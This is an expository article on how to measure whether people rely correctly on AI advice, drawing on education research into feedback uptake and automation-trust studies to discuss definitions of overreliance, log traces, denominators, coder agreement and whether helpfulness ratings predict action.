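# Measuring correct reliance on AI advice from logged follow-through

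## What it means to act on advice, to rate it and to rely on it correctly

Education researchers call acting on feedback "feedback uptake". They measure it in the learner's work, for example by checking whether the next draft changes in response to a teacher's comments. Whether the learner found the comments helpful is a separate question. Companies that run AI assistants have much the same two kinds of record, since users rate the advice they get and the logs often capture what they do next. An uptake measure treats every followed comment as a success, so using this method to study overreliance, which roughly means following AI advice that is wrong, would also require identifying when the followed advice was wrong.

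Suppose a student gets five comments from her teacher on an essay draft. She gives the feedback the top rating in the course survey and acts on two of the comments in her next draft. Suppose also that a man asks an AI assistant to check his expense claim. He gets five suggestions, clicks the thumbs-up, changes two lines and submits the claim.

The two cases look identical in the records. Each person gave a high helpfulness rating and followed two of five suggestions, so each has a follow-through rate (the share of pieces of advice that the person followed) of 40%. The ratings show that both thought well of the advice when asked, and the revised documents show which suggestions they took. We can't tell from these records why they didn't take the other three. They may have skipped them, misunderstood them, run out of time, or read them carefully and thought they were wrong. We also can't tell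 whether the suggestions were any good.

That last gap matters little to the student's teacher, because she wrote the comments and believes them. It is crucial for the expense claim, where he followed the assistant's advice on two lines out of five, a follow-through rate of 40%. If the assistant was right about the two lines he changed and wrong about the three he left alone, he used it perfectly. If it was wrong about those two and right about the other three, all five of his decisions were bad.

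### Receiving, valuing and using feedback

Universities have worked hard to improve how they deliver feedback, for instance by returning comments faster or redesigning the forms. Researchers began to doubt that delivery was the main problem when they looked at what students did with the comments. In slides from a talk, Winstone (2019) quotes a university teacher as saying that some students admitted, at the end of a three-year course, that they had never read any of the feedback they had received. Other students read and value their feedback but don't use it. In 2013, the education researcher Withey called this the "feedback paradox", in which students say feedback matters and complain about its quality, but make little use of what they get.

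Winstone, Nash and colleagues (2017), in *‘It'd be useful, but I wouldn't use it’*, tried to find out why. They ran 11 focus groups with 31 psychology undergraduates, showed each group ten real comments from marked work, and asked what the students would do in response. The groups also ranked ten kinds of support for using feedback, once by how useful each would be and once by how likely they were to use it. The researchers never asked about barriers directly. They let the talk turn to them, and sorted what came up into four:

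- **Awareness** is knowing what a comment means and what feedback is for. One group could not work out what markers meant by "flair".
- **Cognisance** is knowing which strategies and sources of help exist. Some students knew that the handbook contained the grade descriptors, but hadn't opened it.
- **Agency** is feeling able to act. A student may accept that her sentences need work and have no idea how to fix them.
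- **Volition** is being willing to make the effort. One student simply put the feedback in a folder.

All four came up in all 11 groups. The researchers also distinguished more broadly between students who cannot use their feedback and students who will not. They advised dealing with the "cannots" first, since there is little point in motivating someone who doesn't understand the comment. However, the students all studied one subject, 28 of the 31 were women, and the findings rest on their own accounts, which the researchers did not check against their drafts. A later survey in *Building Feedback Literacy* (Winstone, Mathlin and Nash, 2019) also relied on self-reports from students of one subject. Its 92 psychology students rated how often they put feedback into action at 60.5 on a 100-point scale, and how often they ought to at 90.6. These ratings show that students believe they fall short,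 but they don't measure how often students actually act on feedback.

*The development of student feedback literacy* (Carless and Boud, 2018) defines feedback as a process in which learners make sense of information from various sources and use it to improve their work or their ways of learning. On that definition, a comment that nobody uses hasn't yet become feedback. Carless and Boud use the term "feedback literacy" for what students need to take part in this process, and they divide it into four parts: appreciating feedback, judging the quality of work, managing affect (mostly the sting of criticism), and taking action. They propose that the first three make the fourth more likely, but the paper is conceptual and doesn't measure that effect.

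Carless and Boud also say that the need for action gets underplayed, and that students fail to act when they lack the motivation, opportunity or means. If comments arrive after the last assignment of a module, students have nothing left to change, so a low uptake rate reflects the timetable more than the student.

Even a visible change is hard to interpret. Price and colleagues argued in *Feedback: all that effort, but what is the effect?* (2010) that feedback serves several purposes at once, that its effects may come much later, and that the people evaluating it may not be equipped to judge. They thought the learner was best placed to say whether feedback had worked, but conceded that learners do not always recognise the benefit. So education researchers kept opinion and action as separate measures, rather than dropping opinion because action was easy to measure.

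### Trust and reliance

Research on automation, including autopilots and control rooms, arrived at a similar split. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews work on why people rely on machines too much or too little. In one of its cases, the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In another, paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See called these failures "misuse" and "disuse", established terms from which "overreliance" and "underreliance" derive.

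Their main clarification was that trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They placed it in a chain taken from social psychology, where beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent that last step, as when an operator trusts a system and intends to use it but is too busy to switch it on.

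People can also rely on advice they don't trust. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still decides that taking the advice is the best option available. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), on explainable AI, points out that researchers who use only questionnaires may wrongly conclude that people will rely on a system, while those who only observe behaviour may wrongly conclude that people trust it. Trust and reliance are related, but loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's scores on a trust scale accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with the AI's advice.

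A helpfulness rating, such as a thumbs-up, expresses an attitude, but not quite the same one as trust, because the person is judging advice they have already had rather than predicting what the adviser will do. Follow-through is a behaviour. It means doing what the AI advice recommends, including leaving things as they are when the assistant says they are fine.

### Overreliance, underreliance and correct reliance

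To judge whether someone's reliance was correct, a researcher needs an answer key, an independent record of which advice was right. Loosely defined, overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is declining correct advice. Correct reliance, which much of the literature calls "appropriate reliance", is following correct advice and declining wrong advice.

Schemmer and colleagues objected that the loose definition lumps together people whom the AI influenced and people whom it did not. For example, one physician might miss a cancer she would have found alone because the AI did not flag it, while another would have missed it anyway. Both have overrelied under the loose definition, but the AI misled only the first. The strict definition therefore takes into account the person's own first answer. Overreliance then means abandoning a right answer for wrong advice, and underreliance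 means keeping a wrong answer despite correct advice.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found an even split, ten using the loose definitions and ten the strict ones. (The remaining two asked whether the AI's influence did people good or harm.) Their comparison of the definitions, put into plainer terms, looks like this:

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Loose definition | Strict definition |
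|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct reliance | Correct reliance on oneself |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Underreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Correct reliance | Not counted |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Not counted |
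| Right | Right | Right | Correct reliance | Not counted |

The definitions differ in the bottom four rows, where the person and the AI were both right or both wrong to begin with. In a yes-or-no task that means they agreed, and nobody can tell from agreement alone whether the person relied on the AI. The last row matters most in practice because, if users are competent and the assistant is good, it will contain a large share of cases. The loose definition counts them all as correct reliance even though the advice changed nothing.

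The strict definition requires knowing a person's first answer. Of the 22 experiments, 20 got it by having people decide once before seeing the advice and again afterwards, which hardly anyone does in ordinary life. The man with the expense claim did record a first answer, the claim he submitted for checking, but a person who asks an assistant an open question leaves no record of one.

The strict rates can be small. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), where teams answered questions with AI help, wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right, and they missed 3.9% of their chances to be helped. But overreliance rose above 10% when two AIs gave the same wrong answer, so an average over all the advice can hide the conditions under which people go wrong.

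Both definitions are weak because they grade each decision by its outcome, and a sensible policy can turn out badly in a particular case. Schemmer and colleagues accept that if an assistant is right 95% of the time, beats the person on average, and makes errors that look exactly like its correct answers, the person should follow it every time. Yet each error the person follows still counts as overreliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a related complaint, that the usual definition has no formal statistical grounding and can lead to contradictions. It proposes separating how readily people follow the advice from how well they can tell good advice from bad. The complaint seems right, and it affects how to read the term "overreliance", which describes what happened with a piece of advice and doesn't establish that the person was careless.

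### Low uptake and high follow-through

Most of the education research assumes that the comments are sound, which is reasonable because the teacher usually knows more than the student and wants the student to improve. Researchers therefore treat an unused comment as a loss and try to find out what got in the way. The assumption even affects how they classify evidence. One student in the focus groups said that marking was subjective and that grades deserved "a pinch of salt". Another had followed earlier feedback closely and not got the mark she expected. Winstone and colleagues classified both remarks under agency, as signs of disempowerment. They may well be right, but the remarks could also be sensible conclusions about advice that hadn't worked.

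Research on AI advice used to share this outlook. According to Schemmer and colleagues, it mostly aimed to get people to accept more advice, partly because earlier studies often assumed that the advice was perfect, and partly because some advisers, like a salesman on commission, don't want customers to tell good advice from bad. When the advice can be wrong, high follow-through is not good in itself.

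People can score higher on correct reliance by following more advice, without getting better at judging it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which people received recommendations from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some also saw explanations, separate advice for each type of input, or both. Correct reliance by the loose definition rose from 61.8% with the plainest interface to 66.9% with the richest. People with the richer interfaces followed the AI more often but were no better at spotting its mistakes. Their scores rose because most of the advice was correct. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 75%.

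Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people now ask language models for advice about relationships and careers, where no benchmark for a correct answer exists. Without a benchmark, overreliance is hard to define and even harder to count.

Education researchers also want students to judge the feedback they receive. Making judgments is one of Carless and Boud's four parts of feedback literacy, and they cite earlier work suggesting that learners change what they do only once they have decided for themselves that a change is necessary. Dawson and colleagues (2023) describe students who judge which inputs will be most useful and then act. A student who does this well will sometimes be right to reject a comment, but an uptake rate does not distinguish her from a classmate who never opened the file.

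## Define a piece of advice and what counts as following it

Before computing a follow-through rate, a researcher has to decide what counts as one piece of advice, which logged event shows that someone followed it, and which pieces belong in the denominator. Depending on these decisions, the invented log below gives a rate of 30%, 50% or 80%.

### Splitting a reply into pieces

AI assistants rarely give one recommendation at a time. In *L2 students' barriers in engaging with form and content-focused AI-generated feedback*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 45 computer science students in Macao write a short essay in English, get feedback on it from ChatGPT, and respond to each item. One item told a student to suit the language to the audience, avoid jargon and vary the sentence structure. The student disagreed, saying the essay contained no jargon. A coder who marks the whole item as rejected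 will also count the advice on sentence structure as rejected, although the student never mentioned it. Among the reasons for rejection that the researchers classed as inconvenience, 63% concerned items with more than two suggestions, where students picked some and ignored the rest.

It is better to split a reply into the smallest recommendations that someone can follow or decline separately. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) took a similar approach to comments on economics essays. A language model split the comments into "idea units", defined as the smallest units that address a single issue, and matched each one to a marking criterion. Two researchers labelled 100 comments by hand as a check, and the model's splitting and matching agreed with theirs 94% of the time.

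Some advice can't be split into independent recommendations. If an assistant recommends taking the train and booking the 8:15, a traveller who decides to drive cannot follow the second recommendation, so it should count only for people who followed the first. Other advice is too vague to follow. One of the Macao students refused to change anything because ChatGPT had recommended revising a whole paragraph without saying which sentence was unclear. A researcher can flag and exclude such items, as long as the write-up says how many there were.

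Splitting also gives every piece the same weight. Suppose an assistant suggests twelve comma corrections and warns that a tax threshold is out of date. A user who fixes the commas and ignores the warning has a follow-through rate of 92%. Someone should therefore label each piece by importance before seeing what the user did.

### Choosing the trace

Once the pieces are fixed, the researcher needs a trace, meaning the event in the log that counts as following. The obvious candidates are a click on an accept button, any later edit, an edit that matches the suggestion, and overall similarity between the suggestion and the finished text. (None of them works for advice to leave something alone, which produces no edit.)

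Suppose the manager of a small charity asks an assistant to check a grant application. Ten suggestions appear beside the text, each about a different passage and each with a button that inserts the new wording. The log up to the moment she submits looks like this:

| Suggestion | What she does | Clicked accept | Edited the passage | Submitted text matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | Clicks accept and keeps the new wording | Yes | Yes | Yes |
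| 3 | Clicks accept, then restores her own wording | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4, 5, 6 | Types the suggested change herself | No | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | Fixes a typo in the passage and ignores the suggestion | No | Yes | No |
| 8 | Deletes the passage to meet the word limit | No | Yes | No |
| 9, 10 | Changes nothing | No | No | No |
| **Rate** | | **30%** | **80%** | **50%** |

Counting accept clicks leaves out the three changes she typed herself and includes one she later undid. Counting any edit includes a typo and a deletion that had nothing to do with the advice. Counting matching edits comes closest to what follow-through means but takes the most work, because the log must keep the suggestion, the draft and the final version, and someone has to compare them. The clicks are still worth keeping. She may have undone suggestion 3 because she caught a mistake, and only the click shows that she had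 first accepted it.

People often accept advice and then change it. Lu and colleagues built FeedbackWriter, which gives AI suggestions to teaching assistants while they mark essays, and tried it in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. For each marking criterion, the system assessed whether the essay met it and drafted a comment. To discourage overreliance, the designers left the comment box empty until the teaching assistant inserted something. Over 703 essays, the teaching assistants inserted 3,141 AI comments and 1,348 stock comments from earlier semesters. They then edited 806 of these 4,489 comments, or about 18%.

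Some teaching assistants cut the explanation from the AI's comments because busy students skip long ones. One kept an AI comment about substitute goods and added "What kind of substitutes are they?", because the student had used almost the right term and might not have seen what was missing. Others replaced several AI comments with a single one about the underlying misunderstanding. Counting clicks would treat the first two cases as full acceptance and the last as several refusals, even if the replacement drew on every draft it replaced.

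FeedbackWriter also logged acceptance by default, where the AI's verdict on each criterion stood unless the teaching assistant reversed it. Teaching assistants reversed 11.3% of the verdicts, and Lu and colleagues describe the other 88.7% as approved. The teaching assistants said in interviews that they made up their own minds first, and they used the verdicts to assign scores, so they had a reason to check. But the log doesn't show whether they checked an untouched verdict or skipped it, so default acceptances should be counted separately from those made by a click.

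Free writing may leave no click to show whether someone used a suggestion, so researchers sometimes compare the texts. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, asked 47 people to write about a short story by O. Henry, with and without an AI suggestion on the screen. They compared grammatical structure, meaning and sentiment, and also measured Jaccard similarity, which is the number of different words that two texts share divided by the number of different words in the two combined. If a response contains 80 different words, the suggestion contains 60, and 20 appear in both, the similarity is 20/120, or 0.17.

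Similar wording is a poor indicator of whether someone took an idea. Of the 37 people who said they had used the suggestion, 22 mentioned the direction it gave them and only ten mentioned wording. Welzel and Vincent call what they measured "adoption" and reserve "overreliance" for cases of demonstrated harm. They had checked the suggestions for accuracy beforehand, so no participant received wrong advice.

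### RiPPLE and its three kinds of uptake

The largest study here, *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter* (Alsaiari, Lodge and colleagues, 2026), shows how much can depend on the trace. It compared three ways of offering students AI help with their drafts on RiPPLE, a platform where university students write practice questions and other learning resources for one another. The data covered 13,037 students, 51,296 resources and 70 course offerings. The researchers introduced the three workflows in successive semesters and didn't assign students at random.

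| Workflow | Semester and model | What students got | What counted as uptake | Observed uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directed Feedback | First of 2025, GPT-4o mini | One read-only set of comments | An edit as the very next step | 2,716 of 14,425 resources (18.8%) |
| Self-Directed Feedback | Second of 2025, GPT-4o mini | No automatic comments, only an icon that opened a chat | Asking the AI for help and editing at some later point | 32 of 15,548 resources (0.2%) |
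| Enacted Feedback | First of 2026, GPT-5 mini | Comments, a prompt to select suggestions, and a chat about the selected ones | Any edit at any later point | 6,165 of 21,323 resources (28.9%) |

Students in the study used feedback most when the platform guided them through it. A statistical model that allowed for differences between students gave lower figures in the same order: 26.2%, 14.1% and 0.1%. Alsaiari and colleagues conclude that the value of AI feedback depends on both the comments and the workflow around them.

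That may well be true, but these percentages are weak evidence for it, because "uptake" was defined differently in each row. A student who read the comments and did anything else before editing did not count in the first cohort, but would have counted in the third however long she waited. This difference could explain some of the ten-point gap between those cohorts, though we can't tell from the published figures how much. The third cohort also had a newer model and came a year later, when students may have been more used to AI. Alsaiari and colleagues acknowledge all of this among their limitations.

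The 0.2% is even harder to compare. Students in that cohort received no comments unless they sought help, and for 99% of resources they never did. The figure mostly shows that few people click on an optional icon, not that students read AI feedback and rejected it.

In all three cohorts, the study counted any edit as taking up the feedback, whether or not it related to a suggestion. A student who read five suggestions about her answer options and then corrected a spelling mistake in the question would count as having taken up the feedback. The study also counted by resource, so one edit in response to five suggestions counted the same as five edits.

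The Enacted workflow did record a more specific trace, because students could select the suggestions they wanted to work on. They selected suggestions for 63% of resources, more than twice the share they later edited. For at least a third of resources, then, students selected suggestions but changed nothing afterwards.

Quality did not rise with uptake, which is another reason for caution. Other students' ratings of the finished resources averaged 4.22 out of five for Enacted, 4.18 for Self-Directed and 4.13 for Directed. The cohort that almost never saw AI feedback scored slightly higher than the one that saw it every time. The cohorts may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that the comments did harm.

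### Setting a time window

"The very next step" and "any later point" set different time windows for following advice. A short window misses people who think before they act, while a long one includes changes they made for other reasons.

Many tasks have a natural end, such as submitting a form or sending an email, and the version submitted or sent is the best one to compare with the advice. The third suggestion to the charity manager counts as followed if the window closes a minute after her click, but as declined if it closes when she submits.

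Other advice has no natural deadline. Someone advised to change energy supplier might act that evening or in three months. The researcher has to fix a window in advance, and should report the follow-through rate for several windows so that readers can see whether it is still rising as the window lengthens. Advice given shortly before the log ends needs separate handling, because people who haven't acted by then may still do so.

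### Coding partial following and refusal

People also follow advice in part, or in their own way. Chen and colleagues sorted responses into accepting, arguing and ignoring, which separates open disagreement from silence but has no category for partial following. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) labeled what programmers did with AI output as reusing it, adapting it, pushing back, or rejecting it. Their "reject" label covers every case with no clear sign of use, so it mixes people who turned the output down with people who never read it. A log of advice needs codes for following as given, following in part, reaching the same goal another way, openly declining, and not responding.

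Giving partial following half a point can be misleading, because half-followed advice isn't always half as good. If an assistant recommends moving money out of one account and into another, doing only the first step may be worse than doing neither. It's safer to report two rates, one that counts partial following as following and one that doesn't. A large gap between them often means that the pieces of advice were too big.

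Coders should record what people did with the advice separately from what they said about it. One of the Macao students agreed with a suggestion to add detail but left the essay unchanged because of the word limit. Coders should record that this student agreed with the advice but chose not to follow it.

Reasons for refusing deserve their own code because many have nothing to do with whether the advice was right. In a paper on what appear to be the same 45 students, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking the Rejection of L2 Students Toward ChatGPT-Generated Feedback*, classified the reasons behind 167 rejections:

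- The feedback didn't match what the student expected (37.1%).
- Acting on it looked like too much work (34.1%).
- It conflicted with another source (15.0%).
- Something prevented the student from acting (13.8%).

The second and fourth reasons together make up nearly half of the total. Students who gave these reasons may have thought the advice was good. They resemble the students in the focus groups who couldn't use their feedback or didn't want to make the effort. A researcher who read every refusal as a judgment against the AI would misunderstand them.

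The same paper shows how easily a denominator can go astray. Its abstract reports a "higher rejection rate" for feedback on content (58.7%) than for feedback on form, such as grammar (41.3%). The two figures add up to 100%, and they correspond to 98 and 69 of the 167 rejections. So they are almost certainly shares of the rejections. A rejection rate would divide the rejections of each kind by all the feedback of that kind, and the companion paper gives the counts needed to do that:

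| Kind of feedback | Pieces | Rejected | Rejection rate | Share of all rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 222 | 92 | 41.4% | 68.1% |
| Form | 135 | 43 | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Both | 357 | 135 | 37.8% | 100% |

Students rejected content feedback more often, but the gap was under ten points. Most rejections were about content partly because most of the feedback was about content too.

The overall rate also differs between the papers, at 45.9% in one and about 38% in the other. Different rules for borderline replies, such as "I agree with that, but I can't do so", would be enough to produce a gap that large.

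### Checking that coders agree

Disagreements like this are the reason to have two people code the same responses independently. In both papers, two researchers coded the first 15 students together, settled their differences, and then agreed on 87% of the codes for the other 30.

A raw percentage can flatter the coders, though. If people followed 95% of the advice, two coders who wrote "followed" every time without looking would agree perfectly. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

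κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement two coders would reach if each assigned codes at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Correcting for chance agreement can reverse the order of two results. When Lu and colleagues compared a language model's labels with human ones, the two agreed on 98.7% of labels for whether a comment was accurate and 96.1% for whether it encouraged independent learning, but the kappas were 0.850 and 0.908, respectively. Accuracy had the lower kappa because nearly all the comments were accurate, so the agreement expected by chance was about 91%, compared with 58% for independent learning.

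Language models now do much of this coding, and their errors can be as large as the effects under study. The model that Padmakumar and colleagues used matched human judgment on about 80% of labels. With about one label in five in doubt, a difference of a few points between two groups of users means little, particularly if the model makes more mistakes with one group's writing than the other's. Human and model coders should also work without knowing which advice was correct, because they may otherwise be quicker to count a borderline edit as following when the advice was good.

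### Choosing the denominator

An assistant may generate advice that it never displays, display advice that nobody opens, or make advice available on request that nobody requests. The follow-through rate depends on which of these cases its denominator includes.

In RiPPLE's Self-Directed cohort, students edited 32 of 15,548 resources (0.2%) after using the AI. But they had opened the AI help for only about 155 resources (1%), and they edited about one in five of those, close to the 18.8% rate in the Directed cohort. Both rates are correct, but the 0.2% measures uptake across the whole course, while the one in five measures how often students made edits once they had asked for help.

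FeedbackWriter's adoption rate also depends on the denominator. Lu and colleagues report that teaching assistants wrote 6,121 comments and adopted AI suggestions for 3,141 of them, so 51.3% of the comments started with the AI. But the system had drafted a comment for each of 24,853 criteria, so the teaching assistants adopted only 12.6% of its suggestions.

Even the 12.6% doesn't mean that the teaching assistants thought the rest of the drafts were bad. Many drafts praised something the student had done correctly, which a teaching assistant short of time can leave out. About half of the essays were final versions, and the teaching assistants wrote far fewer comments on these because the student wouldn't revise them again. The denominator of a reliance rate should therefore include only advice that called for a decision.

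If the denominator includes only people who open an optional chat, the follow rate does not predict what everyone else would do if the advice appeared automatically, because people who open the chat want help and may be unusually ready to take it. It is safest to publish the number of pieces of advice generated, displayed, opened and followed, so that readers can calculate the rates themselves. Reporting the average rate per person also helps, because a few heavy users can otherwise dominate the total.

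### Estimating what people would have done anyway

Some changes that match a suggestion would have happened without it. The charity manager might have spotted a wrong date on her own before she submitted. The strict definition of overreliance accounts for this by using the person's first answer, but most logs don't contain that answer.

Welzel and Vincent took another approach, comparing every response with the AI suggestion for its task, even if the writer had never seen that suggestion. Word overlap averaged 0.108 among people who saw it and 0.093 among those who did not. About 86% of the overlap therefore appeared without any exposure to the AI, as people writing about the same story will use many of the same words. The difference between the two groups was only just statistically significant. It was larger when the suggestion was a complete answer (0.128 against 0.104) than when it was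 a list of points to consider (0.087 against 0.082, which could easily be chance).

The same method works for separate pieces of advice. The assistant generates suggestions for everyone, shows a random half, and stores the others unseen. The researcher then counts matching changes in both halves:

effect of showing the advice = rate of matching changes when shown − rate when hidden

If people make 50% of the suggested changes when they see the suggestions and 20% when they don't, the advice accounts for 30 of those 50 percentage points. This is an average, so it doesn't show which changes someone would have made alone. It can also be slightly off if seeing a suggestion prompts people to look for similar problems elsewhere. The method suits low-stakes advice because it requires hiding some suggestions, and a warning about a drug interaction, for example, shouldn't be hidden to improve an estimate.

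RiPPLE has no baseline of this kind. An edit counted as uptake only after a student had asked the AI for help, so students who never opened the chat scored zero however often they revised their drafts. The Self-Directed cohort therefore can't serve as a baseline, even though hardly any of its students saw AI feedback.

### What adoption counts miss

Padmakumar and colleagues designed the Offloading Score to distinguish different ways of relying on AI by estimating how much work the AI saved. Two programmers can submit almost identical code, with the same share of it written by AI, even if one asked the AI for the whole feature and pasted it in while the other planned the feature, asked about parts of it, and checked each answer.

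The method starts with a recording of someone's screen, keystrokes and clicks, which a language model turns into a list of steps. A model then picks out the steps in which the person used AI and replaces each with the steps that an average person would have needed without it. The result is a "counterfactual workflow". If the real workflow has n steps and the counterfactual one has m, the score is:

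offloading score = (m − n) / m

Suppose a session has ten steps, two of which involved AI, and the model estimates that those two would have taken five and four steps by hand. The counterfactual workflow has 8 + 5 + 4 = 17 steps, and the score is 7/17, or 0.41.

To test the measure, the researchers hired 40 freelance developers to build small web applications with any AI tools they liked, giving half of them one hour and the other half four. Earlier research had found that people rely more on tools under time pressure, so a good measure should give the one-hour group a higher score. That group's Offloading Score was higher, averaging 0.451 against 0.308 (p = 0.018). The developers' own ratings of mental load hardly differed between the groups. The fraction of code that came from AI was about three times as high in the one-hour group, 0.152 against 0.052, but with 20 people in each group the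 difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.072).

This is thin evidence for Padmakumar and colleagues' claim that their score is more sensitive than simpler measures, though they may be right. Narrowly missing significance in a small study doesn't show that a measure has failed. Their own summary of the recordings also includes a simple count that did about as well as the score and needs no counterfactual workflow. AI was involved in 16.4% of the one-hour group's steps and 9.7% of the four-hour group's (p = 0.03).

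They also asked the developers ten questions about how their own code worked, to test whether higher scores went with poorer understanding. The correlation across the whole sample was weak, at −0.145. It strengthened to −0.440 after the researchers excluded a cluster of people, about 30% of the sample, who had fairly high scores and understood their code well. Removing people who don't fit a pattern usually makes it look stronger, so the second figure is better treated as a hypothesis. Several people in the cluster said they had used AI for features they didn't know how to build, and one described planning back and forth with the model.

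The main limitation is that nobody observes the counterfactual workflow. Human judges found more than 85% of a sample of its steps at least moderately plausible, but it describes an average person, so it will overstate the work saved for an expert and understate it for a beginner. The score also treats all steps as equal, although reading an error message takes much less thought than redesigning a database, and it leaves out any thinking that doesn't show on the screen. Finally, the score doesn't depend on whether the AI was right, so a developer who hands most of a task to a tool that does it well can get the same score as one whose tool gets it wrong.

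## Record helpfulness ratings separately and test whether they predict action

Ratings are much easier to collect than follow-through. A thumbs-up takes one click, whereas matching suggestions to edits takes stored drafts, coders and a time window. Most of the studies below find little or no link between ratings and what people then do, though several could easily have missed a weak one. If people reliably acted on the advice they rated highly, a company could collect only ratings.

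### Collecting ratings that can be compared with action

To compare ratings with actions, a researcher needs a rating for each piece of advice. The man with the expense claim gave one thumbs-up to a reply containing five suggestions, so nobody can tell which of them he liked.

Rating every suggestion would be tiresome and could change what people do, since someone who has just called a suggestion unhelpful may feel bound to ignore it. A reasonable compromise is to ask for ratings on a random sample of suggestions, record who doesn't answer, and check that people follow the sampled suggestions about as often as the others.

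The rating should also come after the person has read the advice but before they know whether it worked. In *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, Niousha, Smith and colleagues (2026) studied an introductory programming course at Berkeley where students could rate an AI tutor's feedback each time their code failed a test. The top option on the scale was "helpful, all fixed" and the next was "helpful, not all fixed". A student can't choose between those without trying the fix, so the rating partly records whether the advice worked.

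Finding advice helpful is different from intending to act on it, so a questionnaire should ask about each separately. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) distinguishes academic reviewers who considered revising their reviews after AI feedback from those who did. Neither attitudes to AI nor earlier use of AI tools predicted whether reviewers considered revising. Only reviewing experience predicted actual edits, and more experienced reviewers edited less (a correlation of −0.30, p = 0.037). They may have been better at spotting poor suggestions, or less willing to change their minds. The researchers tested several factors, so the result could also be chance.

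### An experiment with trainee teachers

Jacobsen, Mertens and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Expert or Peer?*, compared people's ratings of advice with whether they acted on it. They showed 273 trainee teachers at a German university a learning goal for a mathematics lesson. Pupils were to recognise a right-angled triangle and understand the Pythagorean theorem. The researchers had deliberately given the goal three faults: it had no verb for an activity, it described the teaching rather than the learning, and it put several goals into one sentence.

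Each participant received one of 30 messages about the learning goal, chosen at random. Experts had written ten, fellow students ten and ChatGPT-4 ten, all from the same instructions and without names attached. Participants guessed who had written their message and rated it on six scales: fairness, usefulness, acceptance, willingness to improve, positive feelings and negative feelings. They then rewrote the goal with the message still on the screen. The researchers defined uptake as the number of suggested fixes people made, divided by the number of faults the messages had pointed out.

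| Source | Faults pointed out | Fixes made | Uptake | Usefulness rating, by true source | Usefulness rating, by guessed source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 198 | 103 | 52% | 7.52 | 5.87 |
| Expert | 211 | 96 | 45% | 7.24 | 7.91 |
| Peer | 106 | 44 | 42% | 5.98 | 7.00 |

The AI's messages got the highest average usefulness rating, but the messages that people believed to be the AI's got the lowest. Participants recognised AI messages 36% of the time, barely above the 33% expected from random guessing. Among the 85 people who received an AI message, those who thought a fellow student had written it rated it 1.2 points more useful, on a ten-point scale, than those who recognised it as the AI's.

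People may have guessed "human" because they liked the message, so this comparison can't show that the belief caused the rating. But Jacobsen and colleagues cite another experiment that assigned the labels at random, and teachers in that experiment also rated the AI-labelled version lower.

Beliefs about the source had no detectable link with uptake. The researchers also scored each message's quality on nine features, such as whether it explained the problem and suggested an improvement. They then modeled uptake using this score, the true source, whether the participant had guessed it, and the ratings, combined into two averages. Only message quality predicted uptake (p = .001); the p-values for the two rating averages were .88 and .86. The differences in uptake between AI, experts and peers were not statistically significant in this model either.

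A further analysis separated the tone of the messages from their instructional content. A more positive tone was associated with higher ratings for fairness and usefulness but not with more uptake, while better instructional content was associated with both higher ratings and more uptake. If that holds elsewhere, a company could raise its ratings by making its assistant more encouraging without making users any more likely to act on the advice.

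These results are weaker evidence against ratings than they look. The researchers told participants to implement the message's suggestions and not their own ideas, so even someone who thought a suggestion was poor was supposed to follow it. In ordinary use, that person could ignore the suggestion, and a low rating might well have predicted that. The analysis also left out 13 cases with missing or invalid answers, such as an unchanged learning goal. Some of those people may have skipped the task, but others may have left their goal unchanged because they firmly rejected the advice.

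The uptake model included only 160 of the 273 participants. In a sample that size, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.16 to be statistically significant, so the model could have missed a weak link between ratings and uptake. The model also held message quality constant, so it tested whether ratings predicted uptake among messages of equal quality. Using ratings as a stand-in for action depends instead on whether people follow highly rated advice more often for any reason. Better messages got both higher ratings and more uptake, so ratings may weakly predict action when quality varies.

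The link between quality and uptake may not hold in every case either. *Generative AI offers more but students revise less* compared teacher feedback on argumentative essays with AI feedback from two kinds of prompt. A prompt that made the AI reason step by step produced the best feedback by the researchers' rubric, but according to the title, students revised less.

### Changing the label on the feedback

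Jacobsen and colleagues let participants form their own beliefs about the source, whereas Morris and Maes (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Source*, assigned the labels at random. In their study, 148 people recruited online worked through a tutorial on making pictures with code. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all the feedback, using the same prompt throughout and tailoring its comments to each person's program. One group got feedback labeled as AI after five seconds, another got it with the same label after 60 seconds, and a third got it after 60 seconds labeled as coming from a human teaching assistant, so the last two groups differed only in the label.

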